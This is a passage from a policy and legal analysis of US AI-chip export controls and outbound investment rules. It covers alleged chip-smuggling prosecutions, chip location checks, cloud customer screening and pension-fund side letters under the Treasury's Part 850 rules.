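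AI companies' bans on Chinese-owned customers have become useful to data centres as well. If an AI company rents chips abroad and supplies models to Chinese firms, the data centre may have to count that use toward the limit. An AI company that already excludes Chinese-owned customers can truthfully represent that it does not knowingly supply such firms, and can point to its own checks as evidence.

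### Privacy, cost and split workloads

Customers have good reasons to dislike these checks. A start-up may not want to tell a cloud company, which may also be a competitor, who its investors and clients are. Monitoring what runs on the chips would be far more intrusive, and hospitals and banks could not accept it. But most of the useful information is commercial. A provider needs to know the customer's name, who owns it, whom it works for, and how many chips it uses and for how many hours. Providers already collect the chip counts and hours for billing.

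The content of a model is harder to check. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), its response to the 2024 proposal, i2Coalition asked Commerce to let providers rely on customers' certifications about their AI models. This is reasonable for facts that a provider could learn only by reading its customers' data, but it would be too generous for facts in the provider's own usage records. Those records would show, for example, if a customer that certified a small model had kept 3,000 chips busy for three months.

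The cost of checking large customers looks modest. Renting 750 H200s for a year at $2.50 an hour each costs about $16 million, so a $20,000 investigation of the customer's owners would add about 0.1 per cent. But for a provider with 5,000 small customers, even a $500 check on each would cost $2.5 million. Providers can reasonably save the expensive checks for customers above a certain size, such as the 50 chips in the sample clause.

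A size threshold encourages customers to split their orders. Twenty shell companies could rent 40 chips each, 800 in total, without any of them reaching the 50-chip level. If they rent from one provider and train a single model, their chips must exchange data constantly, and the provider can see that traffic between supposedly unrelated accounts. It may also notice a shared payment method. If they rent from twenty providers, no provider can see the whole operation, although training across distant sites is slower and harder, and connecting the sites might make them "linked data centres" under the rule.

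Work that does not need the chips to communicate is much easier to split between data centres. A Chinese company that wants 3,000 H200s to run copies of a finished model can rent 600 at each of five unconnected sites. Each site would supply 9.5 million TPP, and that amount would not trigger a licence requirement at any of them, even if all five operators asked every question in the clause and received honest answers.

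## What chip-smuggling cases show about written promises

The contracts described so far depend on buyers telling the truth. In most of the chip-smuggling cases that American and Singaporean prosecutors have brought since 2025, someone allegedly lied about who would use the chips. The cases show how promises fail but not how often they work, because buyers who keep their promises don't end up in these cases. Few of the defendants have pleaded guilty, and the claims against the others are still allegations.

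### False statements about the buyer

The alleged smuggling in the Earthmade case relied on ordinary end-use documents. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the charges against Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that he gave manufacturers documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then smuggled more than $300 million of servers to China, where the buyers included the government. One order was for 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. A packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur, but soon afterwards one of Lui's associates allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

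Prosecutors say the scheme took place in 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. He could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. A manufacturer that demanded proof of installation in Kuala Lumpur might have found the problem before accepting the next order.

In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, using shipping papers that misstated both the goods and the recipients. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. In Gong's case, they allege that buyers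 claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. The claim about American customers is hard for a seller to deal with, because domestic sales need no export licence and many sellers will ask little about them.

Maximum penalties are a poor guide to the sentence a court will impose. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

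Prosecutors in Singapore have treated the false statement itself as the offence. Three executives of the Aperia group face fraud charges for allegedly telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it bought (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The servers went on to Malaysia, and Singapore's home affairs minister has said it is unclear whether they stopped there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Their final destination matters less to a fraud charge than it would in an American export case, because prosecutors have to show that the executives lied to the suppliers, which they can do without tracing any server to China. Without the written statements, they would have a much weaker case.

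The authorities learned of the exports from an anonymous tip, which AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) says did not come from any government. In November 2026 they also charged a customer of Aperia, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies he helped run. The companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia, and police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of its fraud. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* values them at more than US$100 million and notes that the authorities do not claim every server held Nvidia chips. Shi could face up to 10 years in prison on each of 41 charges. If the charges succeed, Singapore's criminal law will partly serve the purpose of a flow-down clause, because a later buyer will be liable whether or not it signed anything.

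### An audit that the seller carried out

Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, collected written statements, and its compliance team also audited the customer and put holds on shipments. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, with conspiring to send its servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a firm in South-East Asia, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, that false documents presented it as the end user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

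The defendants allegedly defeated the audits from inside. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts the indictment's claims that Liaw and Chang worked to remove the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space. One auditor was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at Company-1's expense while Sun photographed and filmed the servers for him, according to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*. The servers Sun filmed were non-working replicas. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025.

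Super Micro therefore had an end-user statement, evidence of data-centre space and an audit, which is much of what BIS recommends to chip sellers. All of it passed through people who allegedly wanted the sales to continue. The company also had a lot of money at stake. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025 came from the alleged front company.

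Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the case against Liaw and Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) states that the company is not a defendant. Its chief executive says the individuals deceived the company.

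### A warning that may not have reached the server makers

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, denies wrongdoing and has not been charged. Its case matters for contracts because its supplier, Nvidia, grew suspicious and the chips kept arriving. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* gives the sequence. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner in November 2023, after looking at its engineers, customers, financing and data-centre site. American investigators began examining the company in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia staff visited one of its sites, and chief executive Jensen Huang later testified that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let them examine certain boxes. Nvidia then put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list.

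Five months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in servers from a company that assembles them for Nvidia. Nvidia's general counsel has indicated that Nvidia "may not have communicated the sales block" to such companies. Nvidia says it refuses a server maker's sale if the server maker names a blocked customer, so the block depends on the server maker reporting who the customer is. The sample resale clause in the section on chip sales has the same weakness. It requires each buyer to tell its seller who the next customer is, but it does not require the seller to warn its buyers about customers it no longer trusts. Adding a sentence that requires the seller to tell its buyers which customers it refuses would fix this, though a seller would want protection against claims from companies it named by mistake.

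The visits also missed many chips. Bloomberg compared customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia with what Nvidia told the U.S. government it had seen in Megaspeed's data centres, and found that the subsidiaries had imported tens of thousands more chips. After Bloomberg asked about the discrepancy, Nvidia's staff went to separate warehouses and found boards carrying Blackwell chips, still in storage more than half a year after Megaspeed imported them. An Nvidia official would not say how many. Extra chips in a warehouse are not evidence of smuggling, but an inspector who counts only the servers in the data centre cannot tell whether the rest are in storage or in China.

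House Democrats are asking whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation*. BIS says it conducts enforcement "strictly by the book".

The investigations have been slow partly because the evidence is scattered. Since February 2025, Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations in Megaspeed's server purchases. In July 2025 it asked the United States for help getting information from Super Micro, and it later said it had received "limited information or assistance". A buyer could consent in advance, in the purchase contract, to the seller sharing the buyer's statements with investigators in either country.

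In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Reuters' *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as saying that officials had questioned Alice Huang, released her because they had no basis to prosecute, and were still investigating the company.

### How many chips have gone

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It based this on reported cases and other indirect evidence. The Financial Times reported that year that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people who knew of the trade. Because that figure is a minimum for a short period, it is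 not a reliable basis for an annual estimate.

Court cases give a different kind of minimum. The Earthmade order averaged about $281,000 a server. If each server held eight chips, as H100 servers usually do, the sums in the American cases convert to chips roughly as follows.

| Case | Value | What the figure covers | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 | 71,000 |
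| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers allegedly diverted in late April to mid-May 2025 | 14,500 |
| Earthmade | $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled in 2023 and 2024 | 8,500 |
| Hao Global | $160 million | Chips exported, or nearly exported, from October 2024 to May 2025 | 4,500 |

The Super Micro figures are probably too high, because some of its servers held newer and more expensive chips. Even so, this one case could account for from about 14,000 to 70,000 chips, depending on how much of what Company-1 bought went to China.

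Nvidia's sales figures are a poor guide to where its chips go. In a February 2025 filing, Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of the company's revenue, but Singapore's government said that only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips physically came there. Companies were billing through Singapore and taking delivery elsewhere, which is ordinary practice. Nvidia has since reported revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and no longer lists Singapore separately.

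### Inspectors and surprise

Government inspectors do not depend on the seller's staff, but they are scarce. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. One person spending five minutes on each would need 22 working days.

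A random sample would need far less time. If a tenth of the servers were missing or fake, an inspector who tested 30 chosen at random would find at least one of those about 96 per cent of the time. The inspector has to switch each server on and read the chips' serial numbers, because a replica can pass a check of the label alone. The inspector also has to pick the 30 on the spot.

Advance notice matters even more than numbers. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly prepared the replicas before the Commerce inspection, which they could do only because they knew it was coming. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes a bill in Congress for allowing "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the indictment supports the argument on this point.

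American officials have no general right to enter a building in Malaysia or Singapore, and The Business Times calls the June 2025 check at Megaspeed voluntary. A sale contract can require the buyer to admit these officials at a day's notice, along with an auditor whom the seller's sales staff did not choose. The host government may still have to agree. But if the buyer turns them away, it has broken the contract, and the seller can stop deliveries without proving that anything is missing.

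### Chip location checks

Some of these promises would be unnecessary if chips could prove their location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times its reply, which the chip signs with a unique secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a short delay shows that the chip is nearby. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 1,400 kilometres from Osaka, would need at least about 14 milliseconds to answer a server in Osaka, while one in an Osaka data centre could answer in one or two. A slow reply may only mean a congested network, but a fast one is hard to fake unless someone has extracted the key.

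The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some such safeguard. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to location signals, so the Act would not necessarily lead to location signals. If Commerce accepted attestations, it would be adding another signed statement of the kind that these buyers allegedly falsified.

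The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

The bill is close to passing. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that it was already in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, but that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

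Location checks would probably have caught the Earthmade servers if the manufacturer had been monitoring them. They would have been less useful for Megaspeed's warehouses, because a boxed chip has no power and cannot respond to a check. The seller would have to treat a long period without responses as a warning sign, and an honest buyer whose building is late would need some way to explain it. Under the committee's wording, the duty applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would mostly not cover chips already in place. A location signal also would not show that a company in Shanghai was using a chip in Malaysia.

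Sellers can already use their repair service as a cruder check. Nvidia says that after it blocked Megaspeed, it sought and received explicit permission from BIS before replacing failed parts. A seller could require an up-to-date address and a response from the other chips in the same order before every repair.

### Sellers that ignore warning signs

Most of the defendants so far are individuals and small trading companies, but in July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought under another name. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer really was, so a promise about the end user would have been worthless.

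Sellers whose staff only had doubts are harder to deal with. BIS's November 2026 presumption covers a customer that will not answer questions, but Company-1 allegedly answered them all. The most telling evidence in that case came from inside Super Micro, where the compliance team had stopped shipments and others allegedly worked to restart them. Regulators could require a seller to record who lifted each hold and why, and treat a hold that sales staff lifted without a reason as evidence of knowledge. This would place very little burden on an honest company.

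Tougher liability could discourage sellers from inspecting their customers. Nvidia learned that something might be wrong at Megaspeed because it sent people to look. If what visitors notice can be used against a seller, while a seller that never visits has no such evidence in its files, a cautious lawyer would cancel the visits. The rule against wilful blindness is supposed to prevent this, but it is difficult to prove that a company avoided a visit on purpose. A fixed duty to inspect large customers, whether or not anything looks suspicious, would remove the advantage of not looking.

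Some checks do stop sales. A second indictment of March 2026 alleges that three people planned to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia says the buyers did not pass its customer checks and got no chips from it, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That is Nvidia's own account, and it covers only Nvidia. A buyer that one seller turns down can place the same order with another, which will not know about the refusal unless somebody tells it.

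## Fund investors: binding assurances, side letters and the $2 million exception

A venture firm that buys shares directly can question the founder first, but investors in someone else's fund usually cannot, because the fund has not yet chosen its companies when they commit. In a typical private fund, limited partners such as pension plans, insurers and universities each commit a sum, and a general partner invests it. The general partner calls for part of each commitment when it finds a deal, often over about five years. Limited partners stay out of these decisions, and in return they can lose no more than they committed. Many limited partners first see a company's name in a quarterly report, after the general partner has bought the shares.

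### When a stake in a foreign fund is covered

Section 850.210(a)(6) of the outbound rules sets a separate test for these investors. An American's purchase of a stake in a non-U.S. fund is a covered transaction if the buyer knows at the time that the fund will probably invest in a Chinese company in the semiconductor, quantum or AI sector, and the fund then makes an investment that the rules would cover if a U.S. person made it.

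The U.S. Treasury gives the example of an American who becomes a limited partner in Fund A before it has bought anything. Fund A's prospectus says it will invest in leading AI companies, "including those in a country of concern". A year after fundraising ends, Fund A makes a covered investment. The American's own investment is now a covered transaction, because the prospectus gave the American reason to know that such an investment was likely. The stake in Fund A is prohibited if the rules would prohibit an American from making Fund A's deal, and notifiable if the deal would be notifiable.

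The investor's knowledge only has to concern the sector. If a fund's prospectus promised to back small Chinese AI start-ups, all below the current thresholds, the investor's stake would still be covered if one of the fund's later purchases exceeded them. If the prospectus mentioned only Vietnamese retailers and nothing else pointed to China, an unexpected purchase of a Chinese chip designer would not make the stake covered.

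Treasury's example treats the American's whole investment in Fund A as the prohibited transaction, not just the part that reached the AI company. On that reading, an investor that put $50 million into a fund, $4 million of which went into a prohibited company, could face a maximum penalty of $100 million, twice its investment in the fund. Treasury might well ask for much less, but the investor could not know that when it signed.

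None of this applies to a limited partner in an American fund. Such a fund is a U.S. person and must follow the rules itself, so its general partner is responsible for compliance, according to *U.S. Outbound Investment Screening Program* by ILPA, an association of institutional fund investors. Mutual funds and other investment companies registered with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission are also generally exempt, so ordinary savers don't have to check what their index funds hold.

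### The $2 million limit and the binding assurance

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Excepted transaction* (section 850.501) gives an investor two ways to avoid the problem. It can commit no more than $2 million, or it can get a "binding contractual assurance" that the fund will not use its capital for transactions that would be prohibited or notifiable for a U.S. person. The COINS Act keeps an exception for certain limited-partner investments, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. Dechert reports that Treasury's proposed rules would keep both conditions, but National Law Review expects the proposed changes to the limited-partner provisions to add to investors' compliance work.

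The $2 million limit applies to an investor's total commitment across all of the fund's vehicles, whether or not the general partner ever calls for the money. An investor who commits $1.5 million to the main fund and $600,000 to a vehicle that invests alongside it has committed $2.1 million and is over the limit. According to Wolber and Bhavsar (2026), in *Navigating the U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program*, Treasury set the limit because larger investors are more likely to bring prestige, managerial help and access to further finance along with their money. A fixed sum is a crude measure of that, because $2 million is 1 per cent of a $200 million fund but 40 per cent of a $5 million one, where the investor will probably have more influence over the general partner.

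The $2 million exception protects only limited partners. Amidi, the company that paid Treasury's first penalty, had far less than that at stake, but it was responsible for the fund as its parent.

Under either condition, an investor can also lose the exception if the investment gives it more than standard minority shareholder protections in the Chinese company. These protections are mostly vetoes, such as the power to stop a sale of all the company's assets, plus the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. Wolber and Bhavsar report that Treasury accepts a right to nominate directors if every similar shareholder has it, but not a right to appoint them. A limited partner that negotiated a board seat at one of the fund's companies would therefore be outside the exception for that company, whatever the fund had promised about the partner's money.

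A binding assurance keeps a limited partner's stake excepted even if the partner knows that the fund buys Chinese AI companies. An ordinary representation does not have this effect because it is only evidence of what the investor knew. The exception also depends on whether the investor "has secured" the promise. On that wording, it should survive even if the general partner later breaks the promise, or carries it out poorly because it misjudged how much computation a company had used. ILPA accordingly describes contractual assurances as a safe harbour.

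Treasury refused to give signed representations from target companies the same effect as a general partner's binding assurances. The difference is defensible, because a general partner decides where the money goes and can keep a promise about it, while a company may be hiding the facts it is asked to represent. A limited partner can also question only the general partner, who has not yet chosen the companies.

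The promise has to be binding, so a line in a marketing brochure would not qualify, and a promise to make reasonable efforts probably would not either. Wolber and Bhavsar point out that the investor must also get the promise before putting money into the fund. An investor that relied on a promise it could see was empty would risk violating the rules' separate ban on evasion.

General partners increasingly ask to remain free to make notifiable deals. The exception refers to "a prohibited transaction or notifiable transaction, as applicable", which suggests that a promise limited to prohibited deals would protect the investor only against those. If the fund then made a notifiable investment, the limited partner would have to file a notification, normally within 30 days of completion, and would depend on the general partner to tell it about the deal in time.

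### A pension plan's side letter

Suppose an American teachers' pension plan wants to commit $50 million to a $500 million fund in the Cayman Islands. The managers are Singaporeans working in Singapore, so no American controls the fund. Its prospectus mentions Chinese AI companies. The plan is far above the $2 million limit, so it asks for a side letter, which is an agreement between a fund and one investor that changes the general terms for that investor. The side letter might contain this clause:

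> (*Assurance*) The Fund will not use the Investor's capital, directly or indirectly, for any transaction that 31 CFR Part 850, or any rule that replaces it, would prohibit or make notifiable if a U.S. person undertook it. (*Excuse*) The General Partner will excuse the Investor from every such transaction, without waiting for a request. (*Separate vehicle*) The Fund will undertake such transactions only through a vehicle in which the Investor has no interest. (*Accounts*) The Fund will not pay for such transactions, or their expenses, with the Investor's contributions, the Investor's share of sale proceeds, or loans secured on the Investor's commitment. (*Reports*) The Fund's auditor will confirm each year that the Fund has kept these promises. (*Remedy*) If the Fund breaks them, the General Partner will repay the Investor's money with interest and remove the Investor's interest in the company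 concerned.

The words "any rule that replaces it" could save the plan from having to renegotiate. If the side letter covered only Part 850, the general partner could keep its word and still put the plan's money into a Chinese chatbot company with a small model. The current rules allow that investment, but the October 2026 proposal would prohibit it. (The current rules have an exception for money that a fund calls under a binding commitment from before 2 January 2025, so some older investors need no assurance yet.)

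A year later, the general partner agrees to buy $40 million of shares in a Chinese AI company in the prohibited tier. The plan made a tenth of the fund's commitments, so its share would have been $4 million. The general partner excuses the plan and calls the whole $40 million from the other investors, through a separate vehicle they own. The plan's $4 million stays available for other deals. If the company triples in value, the plan gets none of the $80 million gain.

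An excuse right does not always amount to an assurance. Wolber and Bhavsar describe some that wall off an American investor's money automatically and others that let the investor review each notifiable deal and decide. A right to opt out is not clearly a promise that the fund "will not" use the money, and a plan that relied on one and missed a single email could find that its whole stake had become a covered transaction. Some non-U.S. funds only warn investors that they may buy covered companies, leaving each investor to work out whether it can take part. The warning itself harms the investor, because it gives notice that covered deals are likely.

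Leaving an investor out of a capital call may not be enough to keep its money separate from a deal. Many funds borrow for a few months to close a deal quickly and secure the loan on all the investors' commitments. If the Cayman fund borrowed the $40 million this way, the plan's commitment would have helped to pay for the shares even though the plan paid nothing toward them. The exception does not define "using" an investor's capital, so the sample clause rules out such loans.

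Reinvesting sale proceeds creates a similar problem. If the fund sells an Indonesian company for $30 million and reinvests all of it in the Chinese one, $3 million of the plan's money goes with it. To avoid this, the general partner would first have to pay the plan its $3 million or credit it to the plan's account for other deals. For the same reason, the separate vehicle should pay the legal fees for the Chinese purchase. A general partner with one excused investor can track this in a spreadsheet, but one with thirty side letters, each worded a little differently, is more likely to make mistakes.

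The assurance covers the plan's money, not the conduct of its staff. Large investors often have a seat on a fund's advisory committee, which may have to approve deals in which the general partner has a conflict of interest. The general partner might, for example, want the Cayman fund to buy the Chinese shares from an older fund it also manages. If the plan's representative is an American and takes part in approving the purchase, Treasury would regard that person as knowingly directing a prohibited transaction, even though the plan put no money into it. The representative has to stay out of the matter altogether.

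The ban on knowingly directing foreign deals currently prevents an American executive at a Japanese insurer from approving the insurer's stake in an offshore fund if the rules would prohibit an American from buying that stake. In the COINS Act, Congress exempted limited-partner investments in non-U.S. funds from this ban, according to Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025 Updates* (2026). Treasury also proposes requiring notice of notifiable deals that Americans direct for foreign companies, and Torys' *Retooled US Outbound Investment Rules Under The COINS Act* (2026) reports that this requirement would not cover limited-partner investments either. The committee vote in the example would probably remain covered, because it concerns the fund's purchase of shares in a company.

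### Whether the Chinese company gets less money

In the example, the Chinese company receives its $40 million whether or not the pension plan takes part. The table shows who pays. It also includes a case in which American investors committed $300 million of the $500 million and all have the same side letter.

| | Everyone takes part | The plan is excused | All American investors are excused |
|---|---|---|---|
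| Commitments the general partner can draw on | $500 million | $450 million | $200 million |
| The plan pays | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| A Swiss insurer that committed $45 million pays | $3.6 million | $4 million | $9 million |
| The company receives | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

If one investor is excused, the others hardly notice, but if investors with $300 million in commitments are excused, the Swiss insurer has a fifth of its commitment in a single Chinese company. Many investors wouldn't accept that much. The general partner would probably buy fewer shares, look for outside money or drop the deal. Side letters therefore reduce the capital available to Chinese companies only when Americans supply much of a fund's money and most of them ask to be excused.

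The Congressional Research Service quotes Treasury's aim of covering investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits". A passive pension plan conveys few intangible benefits to a company it never meets, so excusing it from the deal removes few of them. The plan still helps the Chinese company indirectly. It pays the general partner a 2 per cent management fee of $1 million a year, some of which goes on the staff who advise the company, and its name on the list of investors helps to attract others. Its money in the fund's other deals also leaves more of the Swiss insurer's commitment free for the Chinese deal.

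The case for the exception is that the alternatives look worse. Banning Americans from any foreign fund that might buy a Chinese AI company would cut them off from much of Asian venture capital, and funds could replace at least some of the money from elsewhere. The assurance keeps American savers from financing these companies or profiting from them, which has some value even if the companies lose nothing. Its effect on the companies is unknown. Investors do not have to notify Treasury of an excepted stake, so the roughly 100 notifications Treasury has received do not show how many funds have given assurances or how many deals those assurances have stopped.

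Market caution may have mattered more than the legal test. Wolber and Bhavsar report that for the first six to nine months, many parties avoided even lawful deals that only needed a notification, and that foreign limited partners, whom the rules do not bind, also demanded strong compliance promises. That caution has since eased, which they attribute partly to a recovery in Hong Kong IPOs.

### Funds of funds and second-hand stakes

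The limited-partner exception also applies to investments in a fund of funds, which buys stakes in other funds, but the promise then has to cover more than one fund. Suppose the pension plan supplies a quarter of the money in a European fund of funds, which then commits $20 million to a fund in Shanghai. The European managers can promise to keep the plan's money out of Chinese AI, but the Shanghai fund's general partner has made no such promise.

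The European managers could ask the Shanghai fund for the same assurance on the whole $20 million, though their German investors might object to missing lawful deals. They could also ask it to excuse only the $5 million that came from the plan, or keep the plan out of the Shanghai fund. If they did none of these, they would have given the plan a promise they had no means of keeping, and Treasury could reasonably doubt that it was an assurance at all.

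An American investor cannot avoid the test by setting up a company to hold the stake in the foreign fund, because Treasury counts purchases made through an intermediary. Similarly, if an American buys shares in a special purpose vehicle (a company that exists to make one investment) formed to acquire a stake in a covered foreign person, Treasury treats the American as buying that stake indirectly.

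Limited partners also sell their stakes to one another before a fund ends. The seller acquires nothing, so the outbound rules do not cover its side of the deal. Unlike the original investor, the buyer can already see from the fund's reports what it buys, so it can hardly argue that it had no reason to know. The seller's side letter is a contract between the seller and the fund, so the buyer should obtain its own before completing the purchase. Price is a poor guide to the $2 million limit. A buyer who pays $1.5 million for a stake on which the seller had committed $3 million takes over the larger commitment, and a cautious one would treat itself as over the limit.

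### Funds that already hold restricted companies

A binding assurance covers what the fund will do with an investor's money. It does not cover companies the fund already owns, but a new limited partner normally acquires a share of those too. Under Treasury's current guidance, a limited partner does not acquire an indirect interest in a covered company when it joins a fund and the fund "then" buys shares in that company. The guidance leaves open whether the same is true of shares the fund bought earlier.

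The proposed rules would treat existing holdings more strictly. According to Dechert, Treasury explained that investing in a fund that already holds covered companies may itself be an indirect covered transaction, separately from the limited-partner test. The $2 million exception applies only to that test, so a new investor could commit less than that amount, obtain a binding assurance, and still make a prohibited investment.

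An investor's protection would then depend on when it joined the fund. Funds often admit investors in several rounds over a year or so, and start buying companies after the first. Suppose two American pension plans sign identical side letters with the Cayman fund, one in January and one in June, and in March the fund buys a Chinese AI company with other investors' money. The January plan is protected because it joined before the purchase. The June plan's stake may be an indirect covered transaction because the fund already owned a restricted company when the plan joined, even though neither plan's money paid for the shares.

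The separate vehicle in the sample clause might solve this. If the March purchase is held in a vehicle that only the non-American investors own, the June plan never acquires any interest in the Chinese company. It would help if Treasury confirmed this in the final rules, since Dechert notes that the proposal also deals with structures that obscure a U.S. person's role. A vehicle set up to keep an American out of a deal does not obscure that person's role, but the documents would need to show an official two years later that it worked that way in practice.

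Older funds would have more trouble. Many bought small Chinese software companies before any rule covered such purchases, and still hold them in the main fund. Under a ban on investing in any Chinese developer of AI, one such company could put an American who buys a second-hand stake in the fund at risk. Continuation vehicles, which a general partner sets up to take over an old fund's remaining companies, raise the same problem. An American limited partner who moves into the new vehicle instead of taking cash is acquiring a new interest, after seeing a list of the companies it will hold. The general partner could sell the Chinese companies first or put them in a separate vehicle, and American investors will probably ask for one of these before they agree to move.

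## Offshore vehicles and foreign funds under U.S. control

A side letter can protect a pension plan whose only role in a Cayman fund is as an investor. Americans who own, manage or advise such a fund have further duties, wherever the fund is registered.

### Why funds register offshore

A Cayman fund's only office on the islands may be its local administrator's. Managers mostly choose the Cayman Islands for tax reasons. The Cayman government does not tax the fund's profits, so a Japanese insurer and a German family office can invest together without paying an extra layer of tax. The investors' lawyers also know the islands' partnership law, which avoids a dispute over which country's law should govern the fund. American pension plans and universities, which are usually exempt from tax, often invest through an offshore company because they would otherwise owe tax on some of the profits a fund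 makes with borrowed money.

Chinese start-ups often have a Cayman parent company, because foreign investors like to hold shares under laws they know and the parent can later list in New York or Hong Kong. If an American venture firm also invests through a Cayman company, its deal with a Chinese AI laboratory may consist, on paper, of one Cayman company buying shares in another.

Under the outbound rules, an American can be liable for an offshore deal if they buy through an intermediary, control the foreign company or fund that buys, or personally direct the purchase. The duties differ in each case.

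| The American's role | If the deal is prohibited | If the deal is notifiable | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys through an intermediary | Has made a prohibited investment | Must notify Treasury | A reasonable inquiry that found nothing |
| Is the parent of the foreign buyer | Must take "all reasonable steps" to stop it | Must notify Treasury | Documented controls, but only for prohibited deals |
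| Directs the foreign buyer's decision | Has broken the rules | No duty now, but a notice under the October 2026 proposal | Recusal |

### Buying through an intermediary

The rules treat a purchase through an investor's own Cayman company as the investor's purchase, and an investor cannot avoid them by using someone else's company. For example, a Californian investor might lend $5 million to a friend's company in Singapore, which buys shares in a Chinese developer of military AI and promises to pass on any gain. No American controls the Singapore company, but the loan lets the investor profit from an investment it could not lawfully make directly.

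The ban on evasion would put the friend in Singapore at risk as well. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025), officials can penalise anyone who evades the rules or causes someone else to break them. The investor might never see the gain without a written promise, but that promise would be the best evidence against the investor.

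### What counts as a controlled foreign entity

Many foreign subsidiaries are real businesses whose own staff choose the investments. The U.S. parent does not make these investments itself, but it has to report notifiable investments in covered targets and try to prevent prohibited ones.

A U.S. person is a foreign company's parent if it holds, directly or indirectly, more than half of the votes in the company or on its board. A Singapore joint venture split equally between an American and a Chinese company is therefore not a controlled foreign entity under this test, although the Chinese company's half is enough to make the venture a "person of a country of concern".

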